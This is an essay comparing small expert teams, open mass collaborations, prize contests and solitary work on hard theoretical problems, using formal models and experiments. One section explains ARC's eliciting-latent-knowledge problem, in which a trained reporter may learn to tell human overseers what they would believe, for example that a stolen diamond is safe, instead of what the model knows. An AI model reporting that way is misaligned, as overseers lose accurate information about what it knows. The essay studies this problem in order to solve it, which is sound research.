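# Small Expert Teams and Open Mass Collaboration on Hard Theoretical Problems

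## Four ways to organize theoretical work, and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Theoretical researchers work mainly by reasoning, which includes proving theorems, designing algorithms and finding the right definitions. They need little equipment, so they can organize themselves more or less as they like. Mathematicians have traditionally worked alone or with one or two others. Since 2009, some have also worked in public, where anyone can join in. Software that checks every step of a proof now lets strangers build on each other's results without taking them on trust. Sponsors have also long offered prizes. Researchers in AI alignment theory, a much younger field, face the same choice of how to organize, but the choice is harder for them because some of the field's main problems have no agreed statement.

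### The arrangements and what they mix together

A Polymath project is an online attempt to solve a mathematical problem in which anyone may post partial ideas. The first ran on the blog of the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers and sought a combinatorial proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result about unavoidable patterns in large grids. Barany's *[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions* recounts that a group ranging from amateurs to elite professionals found a proof in six weeks.

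In a computer-checked collaboration, contributors write proofs in the language of a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that verifies each step. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers used Lean to settle 22,028,942 questions about whether one algebraic law implies another.

A prize contest publicly offers money for a solution or for the best entry, and is open to people the sponsor did not choose. One example, mentioned in *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (Faisal, 2026), is the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

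A closed group shares its work with outsiders only when the work is finished, or never. The group can be a single person. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, worked in his attic for seven years, according to Prospect's *go figure*, and told nobody what he was doing, according to the University of Houston's *Massively Multiplayer Mathematics*.

These examples differ in several respects at once, and anyone who compares "crowds" with "experts" is likely to run the differences together.

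| Example | People | Selection for ability | Who sees unfinished work | Reward | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Polymath project | Many | None at entry | Everyone | A paper under a joint pseudonym | Other participants |
| Equational Theories Project | 34 named authors | None at entry | Everyone | Named authorship | Lean |
| Clay prize | Any number | None at entry | Whoever the entrant chooses | $1 million | Experts, after the fact |
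| Wiles | One | A professional working on his own initiative | Nobody | Credit for the theorem | Referees, after the fact |

The columns can vary independently. A closed group may be as large as a company, and an open project may come to depend on a handful of people even though anyone can join. The polymath blog's *General polymath rules* welcome everyone "regardless of mathematical level" but provide one thread for "full-time" participants who are up to speed and another where casual visitors can catch up.

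The distinction between numbers and sharing matters most for what follows. In *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*, Gowers (2009) asked whether a problem that does not split naturally into many subtasks is best left to one, two or three people, and gave two reasons to doubt it. First, if solving a problem takes luck, more people have more chances to be lucky. Second, people know different things, so somebody in a large group may recognize at once that a lemma another person has proposed is false, when that person might have taken weeks to discover this alone. The first reason applies even if the people never speak to each other, but the second depends on intermediate disclosure, meaning that people share unfinished work while the problem is still open. Others have to see a lemma before they can correct it.

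People who share unfinished work risk losing credit for it. Gowers expected that, with a public, permanent record, participants would instead worry about holding back a good idea, in case somebody else posted it first. He did not think this would work for every problem. On the Riemann hypothesis, for example, he thought people would keep their good ideas to themselves.

On that problem he was right about the search, at least in the attempt that succeeded. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The public came in afterwards, to check it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the 17 million lines of Lean code within a day, after dozens of people had compiled them. Private search and public checking thus went together quite comfortably.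 (The case also makes the "people" column hard to fill in, since a head count leaves out the AI system.)

### Checkability, decomposability and an agreed statement

Which arrangement suits a problem presumably depends partly on the problem's *checkability*, which is how easily and reliably someone can tell whether a proposed solution is right. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that an independently written checker accepted the entire exported proof in under 28 minutes. A philosopher who proposes an answer to a conceptual question such as "When does a machine know something?" can test it against examples but cannot run a program to check it, and two competent readers may disagree about the same examples.

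*Decomposability* is how far a problem splits into parts that different people can solve separately. The Equational Theories Project is an extreme case, since each of its implications is a small conjecture that can be proved or refuted separately. One of them took several months and just over 4,000 dedicated lines of Lean, but nobody working on the others had to wait for it. Solving some implications also settled others. Of the roughly eight million that turned out true, only 10,657 needed a direct proof, because the rest followed by chaining results together or by symmetry. A definition of machine knowledge does not divide in this way, because one person's decision about how it applies to a thermostat constrains how everyone else can apply it to a language model.

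Many people can attempt a problem separately even if it cannot be divided into parts. For example, ten people can each try to prove the same theorem. This is parallel search, and a crowd that is good at it is not necessarily good at dividing labour.

The remaining feature is whether people agree on what the problem is. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted a statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. The dispute about machine knowledge is largely over what the words should mean, and a good statement of the problem might be most of the solution.

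Checkability depends on this agreement even for formal proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. But the software checks whatever statement its user supplies. In autumn 2026 OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers, some with Lean code attached. According to a count from the Lean blog Xena, quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), the code for around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily have concluded that the main theorem had been checked. Two of the four criteria that the Lean and Mathlib communities applied to Alpöge's proof therefore concern the statement. They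 require that Mathlib's version of the hypothesis is correct and that the code proves exactly that version.

### The diamond and the camera

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, even when those systems become more capable than the people who oversee them. It is difficult because training rewards what evaluators can observe. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano warns that penalizing bad behaviour may produce models that simply try harder to avoid the penalty.

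The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, has stated part of this difficulty as a single problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The controls are too complicated for the owner, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a *predictor*, a model that takes a camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose forecast looks good to a human judge.

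A forecast can look good even when the outcome is bad. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an account for general readers, describes a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The human judge sees a diamond and approves. But to forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must somehow take account of the photograph, and in that sense it "knows" that the camera no longer shows the room. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including what its human overseers cannot see.

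The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answers, and hope it would still answer honestly in situations too complicated for them to check. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

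The *direct translator*, the one they want, converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's points and checks whether they lie in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the forecast video from the predictor, and predicts what a person who saw them would believe. If the diamond has been stolen and a photograph covers the lens, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

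Training does not favor the direct translator over the human simulator. Let *z* be the predictor's internal state, *a* the actions, *v* the video and *q* a question. Let *H*(*a*, *v*, *q*) be the answer a person gives after seeing *a* and *v*, and *D*(*z*, *q*) the direct translator's answer. Training penalizes a reporter whenever its answer differs from the label, and people supply the labels, so the label is always *H*(*a*, *v*, *q*). The human simulator also computes *H*(*a*, *v*, *q*), so its penalty is zero if the predictor forecasts the video correctly and the simulator models people well. The direct translator's penalty is zero only if *D* equals *H* in every training example, which requires that the people never made a mistake. At best, then, the two reporters tie, and each human error favors the simulator.

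Adding more examples of the same kind does not help, because *D* and *H* give different answers only where people are wrong about what happened, and trainers cannot label those cases correctly. Since the two tie, the outcome depends on which solution the training process happens to favour, so the argument does not show that training *will* produce the simulator. Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which solution that would be.

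### Builder and breaker

ARC works on the problem through a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a possible world where it might fail, including how the predictor works inside. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce there, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that would do just as well in training. The builder may reply that the breaker's world is inconsistent or that training would not find the bad reporter. The breaker needs a new case if the reply succeeds, and the builder needs a new strategy if it fails.

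Several rounds in the 2021 report concern better training data. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then labels the result truthfully. A reporter that imitates the observers now gets some answers wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates an ideal observer who checks for every trick a human operator could think of. This reporter passes the training but still misses tricks that depend on physics no human understands.

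The builder then lets AI assistants teach people that physics. The breaker answers that automatically adjusting a network to fit data may acquire such knowledge with much less computation than any process people can follow, so with comparable computation people would still be unable to learn some of what the predictor knows. Finally, the builder has people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. The breaker points out that the best model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", which would leave people unable to label anything except the video itself.

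In the basic test case, both the predictor and the human reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The report admits that real neural networks are messier, but defends the case because it is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, and because it would be odd for a method that copes with messy systems to fail on a tidy one. This seems a fair defence for someone who wants a guarantee. However, it also makes the breaker's job easy, and a strategy that loses the game might still work well on the systems people actually build. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for outsiders, acknowledges that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

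### What would count as a solution

According to the report's appendix, a solution consists of a modified model and a way to train it. Training must take a similar amount of computation to training the original, and the new model must run in similar time and do about as well at its old task when nobody asks it anything. These three conditions are measurable. The fourth and most important is that, when somebody does ask a question, the model must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another.

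There is no formal definition of what a model "knows", but Christiano and colleagues offer three informal signs: the question is about something concrete in the world, the model understands how people use the relevant words, and some feature of its computation tracks the thing in question and helps it predict. They do not expect a formal definition before the problem is solved, and until then they leave the final decision to human judgement.

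This is why no proof assistant can certify a solution to ELK as currently stated. Lean could check a theorem about a formal substitute, for instance that a certain penalty always favours the direct translator in a certain class of Bayes nets. But somebody would still have to decide whether the substitute captured what "knows" was supposed to mean, and Lean couldn't check that decision. Some other problems in alignment theory are far more definite. In 2026, for example, the Alignment Research Center launched a contest to improve its algorithms for estimating the behaviour of random neural networks.

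Failures of ELK strategies are much easier to recognize than successes. In the counterexamples so far, the report argues, the bad reporter is so clearly wrong about such an obvious fact that the vagueness of "knows" makes no difference. ARC's stated goal is a strategy for which it can think of no counterexample. Whether it can think of one depends on the search as much as on the strategy, so the strength of this evidence depends on how many people looked, how able they were, and whether they knew what others had already tried. The organization of the work is therefore part of the evidence that a proposed solution is good, which is not true of a proof that Lean has checked.

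### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models of research communities can show that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, and they let a theorist vary how much people share while holding the number of people fixed. However, they cannot show that real researchers behave as the model assumes. Experiments can establish cause because the experimenter decides who shares with whom, but the tasks have to be short and usually have answers the experimenter already knows, so the results may not carry over to problems that take years.

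Publication data cover far more cases than anyone could study by hand, but they record only finished work. People also choose their own teams and problems, so a difference between large and small teams may reflect what each chose to work on. Citations measure attention rather than correctness.

Case histories describe real research and can show how a particular idea passed from one person to another, but they are not a representative sample. Organizers pick problems that suit their method. Bolan and colleagues say that they chose theirs to be particularly amenable to crowdsourcing and computer assistance, so its success is weak evidence of how their method would do on a typical open problem. Successes are also remembered more often than failures, and this bias affects some arrangements more than others. A Polymath project that stalls leaves its comments online, and The polymath blog links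 to a public list that includes inactive projects. A mathematician who works in secret for seven years and fails may leave no record. If a hundred people had worked this way and only one had succeeded, the visible record would contain only the successful attempt.

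## What mathematical models of research communities predict

The simplest model of a crowd is parallel search, in which people search without contact with each other. In more elaborate models, researchers choose between methods, exchange results, hand over half-finished solutions or compete for money. The numbers below are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

### Many independent attempts

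If *n* people attempt a problem independently and each succeeds with probability *p*, then all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

ARC's 2022 contest on ELK drew 197 entries. If each entry to a contest of that size had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 1 − 0.999¹⁹⁷, or about 18%, compared with 0.1% for a single entrant. This large gain doesn't require anyone in the crowd to be better than the single entrant.

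Now suppose that the entries fall into ten families, each built on one idea, and that all the entries in a family succeed or fail together. The 197 entries then amount to ten attempts, so the chance of success falls to 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%, and a thousand more entries in the same families would not raise it.

Independence is the assumption that fails most clearly for a conceptual problem, because people who have read the same description and the same list of failed strategies are likely to think of the same next step. Sharing unfinished work could reduce or increase this duplication. It shows people which ideas others have tried, but it may also draw them all towards the same idea.

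### Recognizing a right answer

The 18% is the chance that there is a right answer somewhere in the pile, and somebody still has to find it. Suppose that a reviewer accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 197 entries, this reviewer will on average accept about ten wrong ones and 0.18 right ones. The probability that an accepted entry is right is

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.8%.

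This figure depends on how often the reviewer accepts a wrong answer compared with how often an entrant produces a right one. Attracting more entries does not raise it, because the added entries contain right and wrong answers in the same proportion as before. The table varies only how often the reviewer accepts wrong answers.

| Share of wrong answers that the reviewer accepts | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
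|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 47% |
| 0.0001% | 99.9% |

A proof assistant belongs near the bottom of the table, if people agree on the statement it is checking. Rejecting right answers harms trust much less than accepting wrong ones. If a checker accepted only half of the right answers and one in a million of the wrong ones, 99.8% of the answers it accepted would still be right. Someone whose correct proof fails to compile can also repair it and resubmit it.

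Several weak reviewers can make up for the lack of a strong one, but only if they make different mistakes. If three independent reviewers, each as fallible as the one above, all had to approve an entry, an approved entry would be right about 85% of the time. But if three ELK researchers cannot think of a counterexample to a strategy, they may all have missed one for the same reason, and then the second and third opinions add little. For related reasons, *The more the merrier?*, a 2018 study of group decisions, warns that large groups might not be preferable for complex problems whose right answers are hard to demonstrate.

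### Ability against numbers

The calculations so far treat everyone as equally able. To weigh ability against numbers, suppose that the quality of people's attempts follows a normal distribution. The best attempt among 5 people is then on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best among 100 is about 2.51 above it. Going from 5 people to 100 therefore raises the best attempt by about 1.35 standard deviations, while going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only another 0.73.

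Five experts beat a crowd of 100 on this measure if their attempts vary as much as the crowd's and average more than 1.35 standard deviations higher. With a lead of 1.5, the experts' best attempt is on average 2.66 standard deviations above the crowd's average, compared with 2.51 for the crowd's best. With a lead of 1, the experts' best averages 2.16, below the crowd's.

The average best attempt is a sensible measure when a slightly better answer is worth slightly more, but an attempt at a theorem either proves it or does not. If success requires an attempt at least 2 standard deviations above the crowd's mean, the crowd succeeds 90% of the time and the five experts with a lead of 1 succeed 58% of the time. If it requires an attempt at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, the crowd's chance drops to 0.32% and the experts' to 0.67%. The experts' advantage on the harder problem depends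 on how quickly the normal distribution thins out at its extremes, and the crowd does better if very good attempts are more common than that distribution implies.

It also depends on the experts being outside the crowd. If they are part of it, the crowd's best attempt is at least as good as theirs, so an open project that attracts the experts loses nothing in this model. The case for keeping them separate has to rest on something the model leaves out, such as the time they would spend reading weak contributions.

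For a conceptual problem, the most doubtful assumption is that somebody can pick out the best attempt. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality. The top-scoring entry is then, on average, only half as far above its group's mean as the group's best entry, or 1.25 standard deviations for the crowd and 0.58 for the experts. The experts now need a lead in mean quality of only 0.67 standard deviations to win. Poor judging hurts the crowd more because the crowd's advantage comes from its few exceptional entries, which a poor judge is liable to miss.

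### Dividing people between methods

Researchers also choose which approach to try. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building models. They all agree that crystallography is more likely to work, so they all use it. If only model-building can succeed on this molecule, they all fail, although each chose reasonably.

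Kitcher works out how a planner would divide *N* chemists. In one version, the chance that method *i* succeeds with *n* people working on it is *p*ᵢ(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ), where *p*ᵢ is the most that any amount of work could achieve and *k* measures how quickly work pays off. He assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance is the sum of the two. This sum is largest when the number of people on the better method is

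*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*.

The planner should divide the community whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*. This condition is more likely to hold when the methods are close in promise, there are many people, or a method's chance of success rises quickly as people join. For example, suppose there are 50 chemists, *k* = 0.1, and the limits are 0.6 and 0.3. If all 50 use the better method, their chance of success is about 60%. If 28 use it and 22 use the other, the chance is 83%.

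If the chemists are selfish enough, they will divide themselves well between the two methods without a planner. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the winner. Each person's chance of winning is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. Chemists leave the crowded method as long as the other gives them a better chance. In Kitcher's example, they settle with 36 on one method and 14 on the other, and the community's chance of success is 81%, almost as high as with a planner.

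Selfishness can also keep researchers from switching to a better method. If the method achieves little until a critical mass of people is working on it, nobody gains by switching first. Kitcher's remedy is the laboratory, whose director can move several people at once. This argument supports organized groups within a large community, even if their members are no more capable than other researchers and keep no secrets.

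Science has a reward of roughly this kind in the priority rule, which credits whoever makes a discovery first and gives little to anyone else, however close they were. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains the rule as a way of spreading effort over research programs so that society benefits as much as possible. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that this defence assumes findings will replicate, even though the rule discourages replication. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, doubt that the rule rewards people fairly, given how news of results spreads through a community. Kitcher's model also leaves out the risk of losing credit by sharing unfinished work, because his chemists have no partial results to share.

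Kitcher explicitly assumes that any answer is "recognizably either correct or incorrect", but this assumption fails for conceptual problems. If experts disagree about whether a strategy for ELK works, they will also disagree about whether anyone has solved the problem. The chemists in his model also know from the start which methods exist and how promising each is, whereas finding a method may be most of the work on a conceptual problem.

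### When news travels too fast

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) models researchers who, unlike Kitcher's chemists, learn from each other as they work. He finds that they can learn too much from each other too soon.

In his introductory example, four medical researchers are comparing a new treatment with an old one that they understand well. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both get mildly discouraging results, which would occur 40% of the time if it were better and 60% of the time if it were worse. The chance of two such results is therefore 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. When all four researchers pool these results, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Now nobody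 thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tries it, and no further evidence arrives to correct the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would have kept using the new treatment.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In a *complete* network everyone sees everyone's results, while in a *cycle* each person sees only the results of two neighbours. The cycle settled on the better treatment more often, but it took longer. Zollman also tested every possible network of up to six people and again found that denser networks were faster but less reliable. In a sparse network, a run of bad luck discourages only a few people, and the others keep collecting evidence. Good results also reach only a few people at a time, so the group takes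 longer to settle.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that this effect occurs only under narrow conditions. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network was under two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. Larger communities also had little to gain from the cycle. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs, after an average of 20 rounds, while the cycle reached it in every run but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

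The effect is strongest when there are few researchers, little evidence arrives at a time, and the options are hard to tell apart. A small field working on a hard theoretical problem may well be in this position. But isolation is only one way to keep an unpopular option alive. In a 2010 extension described by Rosenstock and colleagues, Zollman found that researchers with stubborn initial beliefs can have the same effect. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer stubborn or adventurous researchers, or higher standards of evidence, to isolation because these allow everyone to use all the data. They also cite a related model in which researchers often try the option they think is worse, and in that model the complete network did better than the cycle. These remedies all create *transient diversity*, meaning that a group keeps several options open for a while before it agrees. *Maintaining Transient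 Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends this explanation to many other ways of improving group decisions, including noisy communication.

For conceptual problems, the weakest assumption in Zollman's model is that researchers can tell each other only how well an option has done so far. They choose between options that everyone already knows, and they cannot suggest a new one or repair a colleague's argument. The model therefore includes a drawback of sharing intermediate results but omits the main benefit, the one Gowers hoped for when he proposed open collaboration. A valid counterexample also differs from an unlucky trial, since it refutes a proposal however many people hear of it. The danger Zollman describes is more plausible when the news is vaguer. If a community hears that several attempts of a certain kind have failed, everyone may give up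 on an approach that one more attempt would have rescued.

### Handing over unfinished work

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, present a model in which the members of a group build on each other's progress. They found that a team picked at random did better than a team of the best individual performers, a result now widely known as "diversity trumps ability".

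Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. It uses a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height between 1 and 100 that represents the quality of an answer. A problem solver is a list of three different numbers from 1 to 12. A solver with the list 3, 7, 11 that starts at point 112 checks point 115 and moves there if it is higher. It then checks the point seven places ahead of its current position, and keeps cycling through the list until none of the three numbers leads to a higher point. A team works in relay, with each member starting where the previous one got stuck, until no member can find a higher point.

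Out of 1,320 possible solvers, Grim and colleagues took the nine with the best individual scores and compared them with nine picked at random. The random team reached an average height of 94.82, against 92.53 for the best nine, and won on 97.6% of 1,000 landscapes. The best solvers for a given landscape tend to resemble each other, so they tend to get stuck in the same places. On one landscape, for example, all nine had both 4 and 12 in their lists.

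Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates with a small example. Four answers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, are worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. One solver can get from *a* to *b* and from *c* to *d*, but gets stuck at *b*. Another can only get from *b* to *c*. The first does better on average, but if the group starts at *a*, any number of copies of the first solver will stop at *b*. Together, the two solvers can get from *a* to *b* to *c* to *d*. They succeed only because they share unfinished work. If each worked alone from *a* and the group kept the better result, it would end up with *b*.

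Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argues that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. It assumes that whenever the group gets stuck short of the best answer, some solver in the pool can make progress, so a group that contains every kind of solver always reaches the best answer. It also assumes that each solver sometimes fails when working alone, and that copies of one solver do no better than one. Thompson gives the example of a pool with six solvers and unlimited copies of each. Fifty random picks will almost certainly include all six kinds, while the best fifty out of 10,000 random picks will almost certainly be fifty copies of the best solver. The theorem therefore compares a group that has every kind of solver with a group that has, in effect, one member. Real experts are not copies of each other, and people working together can divide up a task instead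 of all doing the same part.

Thompson also found a gap in the theorem. If two answers are equally good, solvers can move back and forth between them without getting closer to the best one. When she reran the simulation, teams chosen to be as different as possible did worse than the median random team, which suggested to her that the random teams succeeded because of randomness rather than diversity. Grim and colleagues reply that the gap is easy to close and that some diverse teams regularly beat random ones.

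Grim and colleagues have a different objection, which matters more for comparing experts with crowds. Because the heights are random, a solver that does well on one landscape is no more likely than any other to do well on the next. The "best" solvers are therefore lucky rather than expert, since an expert can be expected to do well on new problems in the same field. When Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar heights, success on one landscape did predict success on another, and teams of experts typically beat more diverse teams. Romaniega also proves an "ability trumps diversity" theorem in a similar framework without the copies. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a 2012 simulation study, cites earlier research in which ability tended to matter more on difficult technical or mathematical problems.

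These replies do not show that experts are generally better either. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a later analysis of Hong and Page's models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. A narrower point still holds, that a weaker contributor is valuable if he or she can make progress where the stronger ones get stuck. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, found that whether people should work in relay or make separate attempts depends on their skill and the complexity of the problem.

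The relay works because all the solvers measure height in the same way, so each can tell at once whether a step is an improvement. Romaniega lists this shared measure first among the theorem's assumptions, and it is the one that conceptual problems most clearly violate. If someone working on ELK replaces the vague word "knows" with a precise definition, one colleague may see progress while another thinks the definition misses the point of the problem. They then have no agreed point from which to continue the relay.

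### More entrants, less effort

All these models assume that each person does the same amount of work however many others are involved. Contest theory drops that assumption. In a standard version, each entrant chooses how much to spend on effort, and their chance of winning equals their share of total spending. If an entrant spends *x* and the others spend *Y* in total, the entrant's expected gain from a prize of *V* is *Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*. This is greatest when *VY* = (*x* + *Y*)². With *n* identical entrants, *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, so each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². For a prize of $100,000, the results are as follows.

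| Entrants | Effort by each | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| 10 | $9,000 | $90,000 |
| 100 | $990 | $99,000 |

A contest with more entrants attracts slightly more work in total, but each entrant does much less. This is a serious drawback if a problem takes long preparation. Suppose that nobody can solve the problem with less than $5,000 worth of work, and that the entrants do not know this. With 18 entrants, each does enough work to have a chance of solving it, but with 19, each does too little.

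A sponsor may still prefer the bigger contest, because only the best entry matters and a larger field is more varied. The management researchers Christian Terwiesch and Yi Xu argued in 2008 that this variety can outweigh the loss of effort. In the earlier example using the normal distribution, going from 10 entrants to 100 raises the expected best entry by about 0.97 standard deviations. If the spread stays the same, the larger contest is better as long as cutting each person's effort from $9,000 to $990 lowers the average entry by less than that. This seems plausible when success depends on a lucky idea, and much less so when people need months to understand the problem.

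In this model, extra effort always improves an entrant's chance of winning, but it benefits the sponsor only to the extent that it improves the answer. If the judges of a conceptual problem cannot reliably tell a right answer from a persuasive one, an hour spent on presentation may improve an entrant's chance as much as an hour spent looking for errors. Entrants also have no reason to point out flaws in a rival's proposal before the deadline, even though outside criticism may be the best test a conceptual proposal can get.

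## Controlled experiments on sharing, isolation and group problem solving

An experimenter can give the same problem to two groups of similar size and ability and let only one group share unfinished work. In the experiment described here that is most like research, programmers worked for two weeks on a computational biology problem. Most of the others use games that take an hour or two.

### Programmers who could see each other's code

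Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a platform for programming contests. Participants worked on a problem from Harvard Medical School, writing an algorithm to work out which gene segments a genetic sequence came from. An automated test ran each submission on 100,000 sequences and scored it for accuracy and speed.

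Boudreau and Lakhani ranked the participants by skill, divided the ranking into consecutive sets of three, and randomly assigned one member of each set to each of three groups. In the *final disclosure* group, everyone could see the scores, but nobody could see anyone else's code until the two weeks were over. In the *intermediate disclosure* group, everyone could read each submission immediately. A mixed group kept its code private for the first week and shared everything in the second.

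The two main groups each had $1,000 a week in prize money. With final disclosure, all of it went to the five best entries. With intermediate disclosure, half went to the five best entries and half to the people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

| | Final disclosure | Mixed | Intermediate disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
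| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Final score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

People put in much less effort when they had to share. Fewer took part, and those who did made about three submissions each instead of seven. In a survey that 60% of them answered, they reported working 10.0 hours on average, compared with 14.1 under final disclosure.

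The prizes may explain part of this drop, since the weekly first prize was $250 with intermediate disclosure and $500 without it. Boudreau and Lakhani split the money on purpose because they argue that sharing unfinished work makes it harder to reward the right person, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of visible code from the effect of a smaller first prize. The number of submissions is also an imperfect measure of effort, because some people may have held back code to keep it from their rivals, or learned from other people's submissions instead of testing their own.

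Of the 33 people who submitted something under intermediate disclosure, 30 looked at other people's code, examining an average of 34 submissions each.

The evidence that sharing narrowed the search is weaker than the count of approaches suggests. Three experts recorded which of ten techniques each submission used, and each combination of techniques counted as one approach. The sharing group tried fewer approaches, but it made less than a third as many submissions, so it tried more than twice as many approaches per submission. Boudreau and Lakhani point out that all of the sharing group's submissions used approaches with above-median potential. However, they measured an approach's potential by the best score anyone reached with it, so an approach could look promising because the sharing group had refined it.

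The way the scores moved is better evidence. Most people's scores climbed together under intermediate disclosure, staying close to the best score so far, as one would expect if people were building on the leader's code. Under final disclosure, individual scores rose and fell independently.

The sharing group produced the best algorithm by a wide margin and did less work. But its median score was no better, so the benefit went to the people near the top. The median matters little to a sponsor who needs only one good algorithm.

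Boudreau and Lakhani ran each arrangement only once, so a single exceptional programmer could have raised the best score in either group. When people share code, one exceptional submission can also lift many other scores. The mixed group makes a fluke less likely, since its results fall between the other two on every row of the table except the median. Boudreau and Lakhani still warn against generalizing from the higher scores under intermediate disclosure, but they expect the trade-off between motivating people and letting them reuse each other's work to generalize. They also chose a problem that allows steady improvement. On a problem with a single correct answer, a partial answer may be useless to the person who copies it.

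### Networks, pairs and breaks

Other experimenters have varied who sees whose answers. Their designs resemble Zollman's model of scientific communities, except that participants search a large set of possible answers instead of choosing between two treatments.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts published an influential study of this kind in 2012. Groups of 16 people played an online game in which they searched a map for the most rewarding spot. Each player could see where certain others had searched and what they had earned, and Mason and Watts compared eight networks of who could see whom. The map had features that were supposed to favour networks that spread information slowly, but *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, a later simulation study, reports that the faster networks did better.

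Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, used a different game and got the opposite result. They asked 144 students, in groups of six, to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus by combining three ingredients at a time. Two of the 56 possible starting combinations produced a new ingredient, and each began a separate line of development, A or B. A player could go three steps along either line, but the fourth step required the third ingredient from both lines.

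In the 12 fully connected groups, all six players saw each other's results after every trial. In the 12 partly connected groups, players worked in pairs for the first 36 of the 72 trials, and then individual players made short visits to other pairs. Seven of the partly connected groups reached the third ingredient on both lines and then combined them, while none of the fully connected groups reached it on both. The fully connected groups were ahead at first, but on average they had found their best remedy after 35 trials and made no further progress. By then, players on the leading line would have had to accept lower scores for a while to develop the other one.

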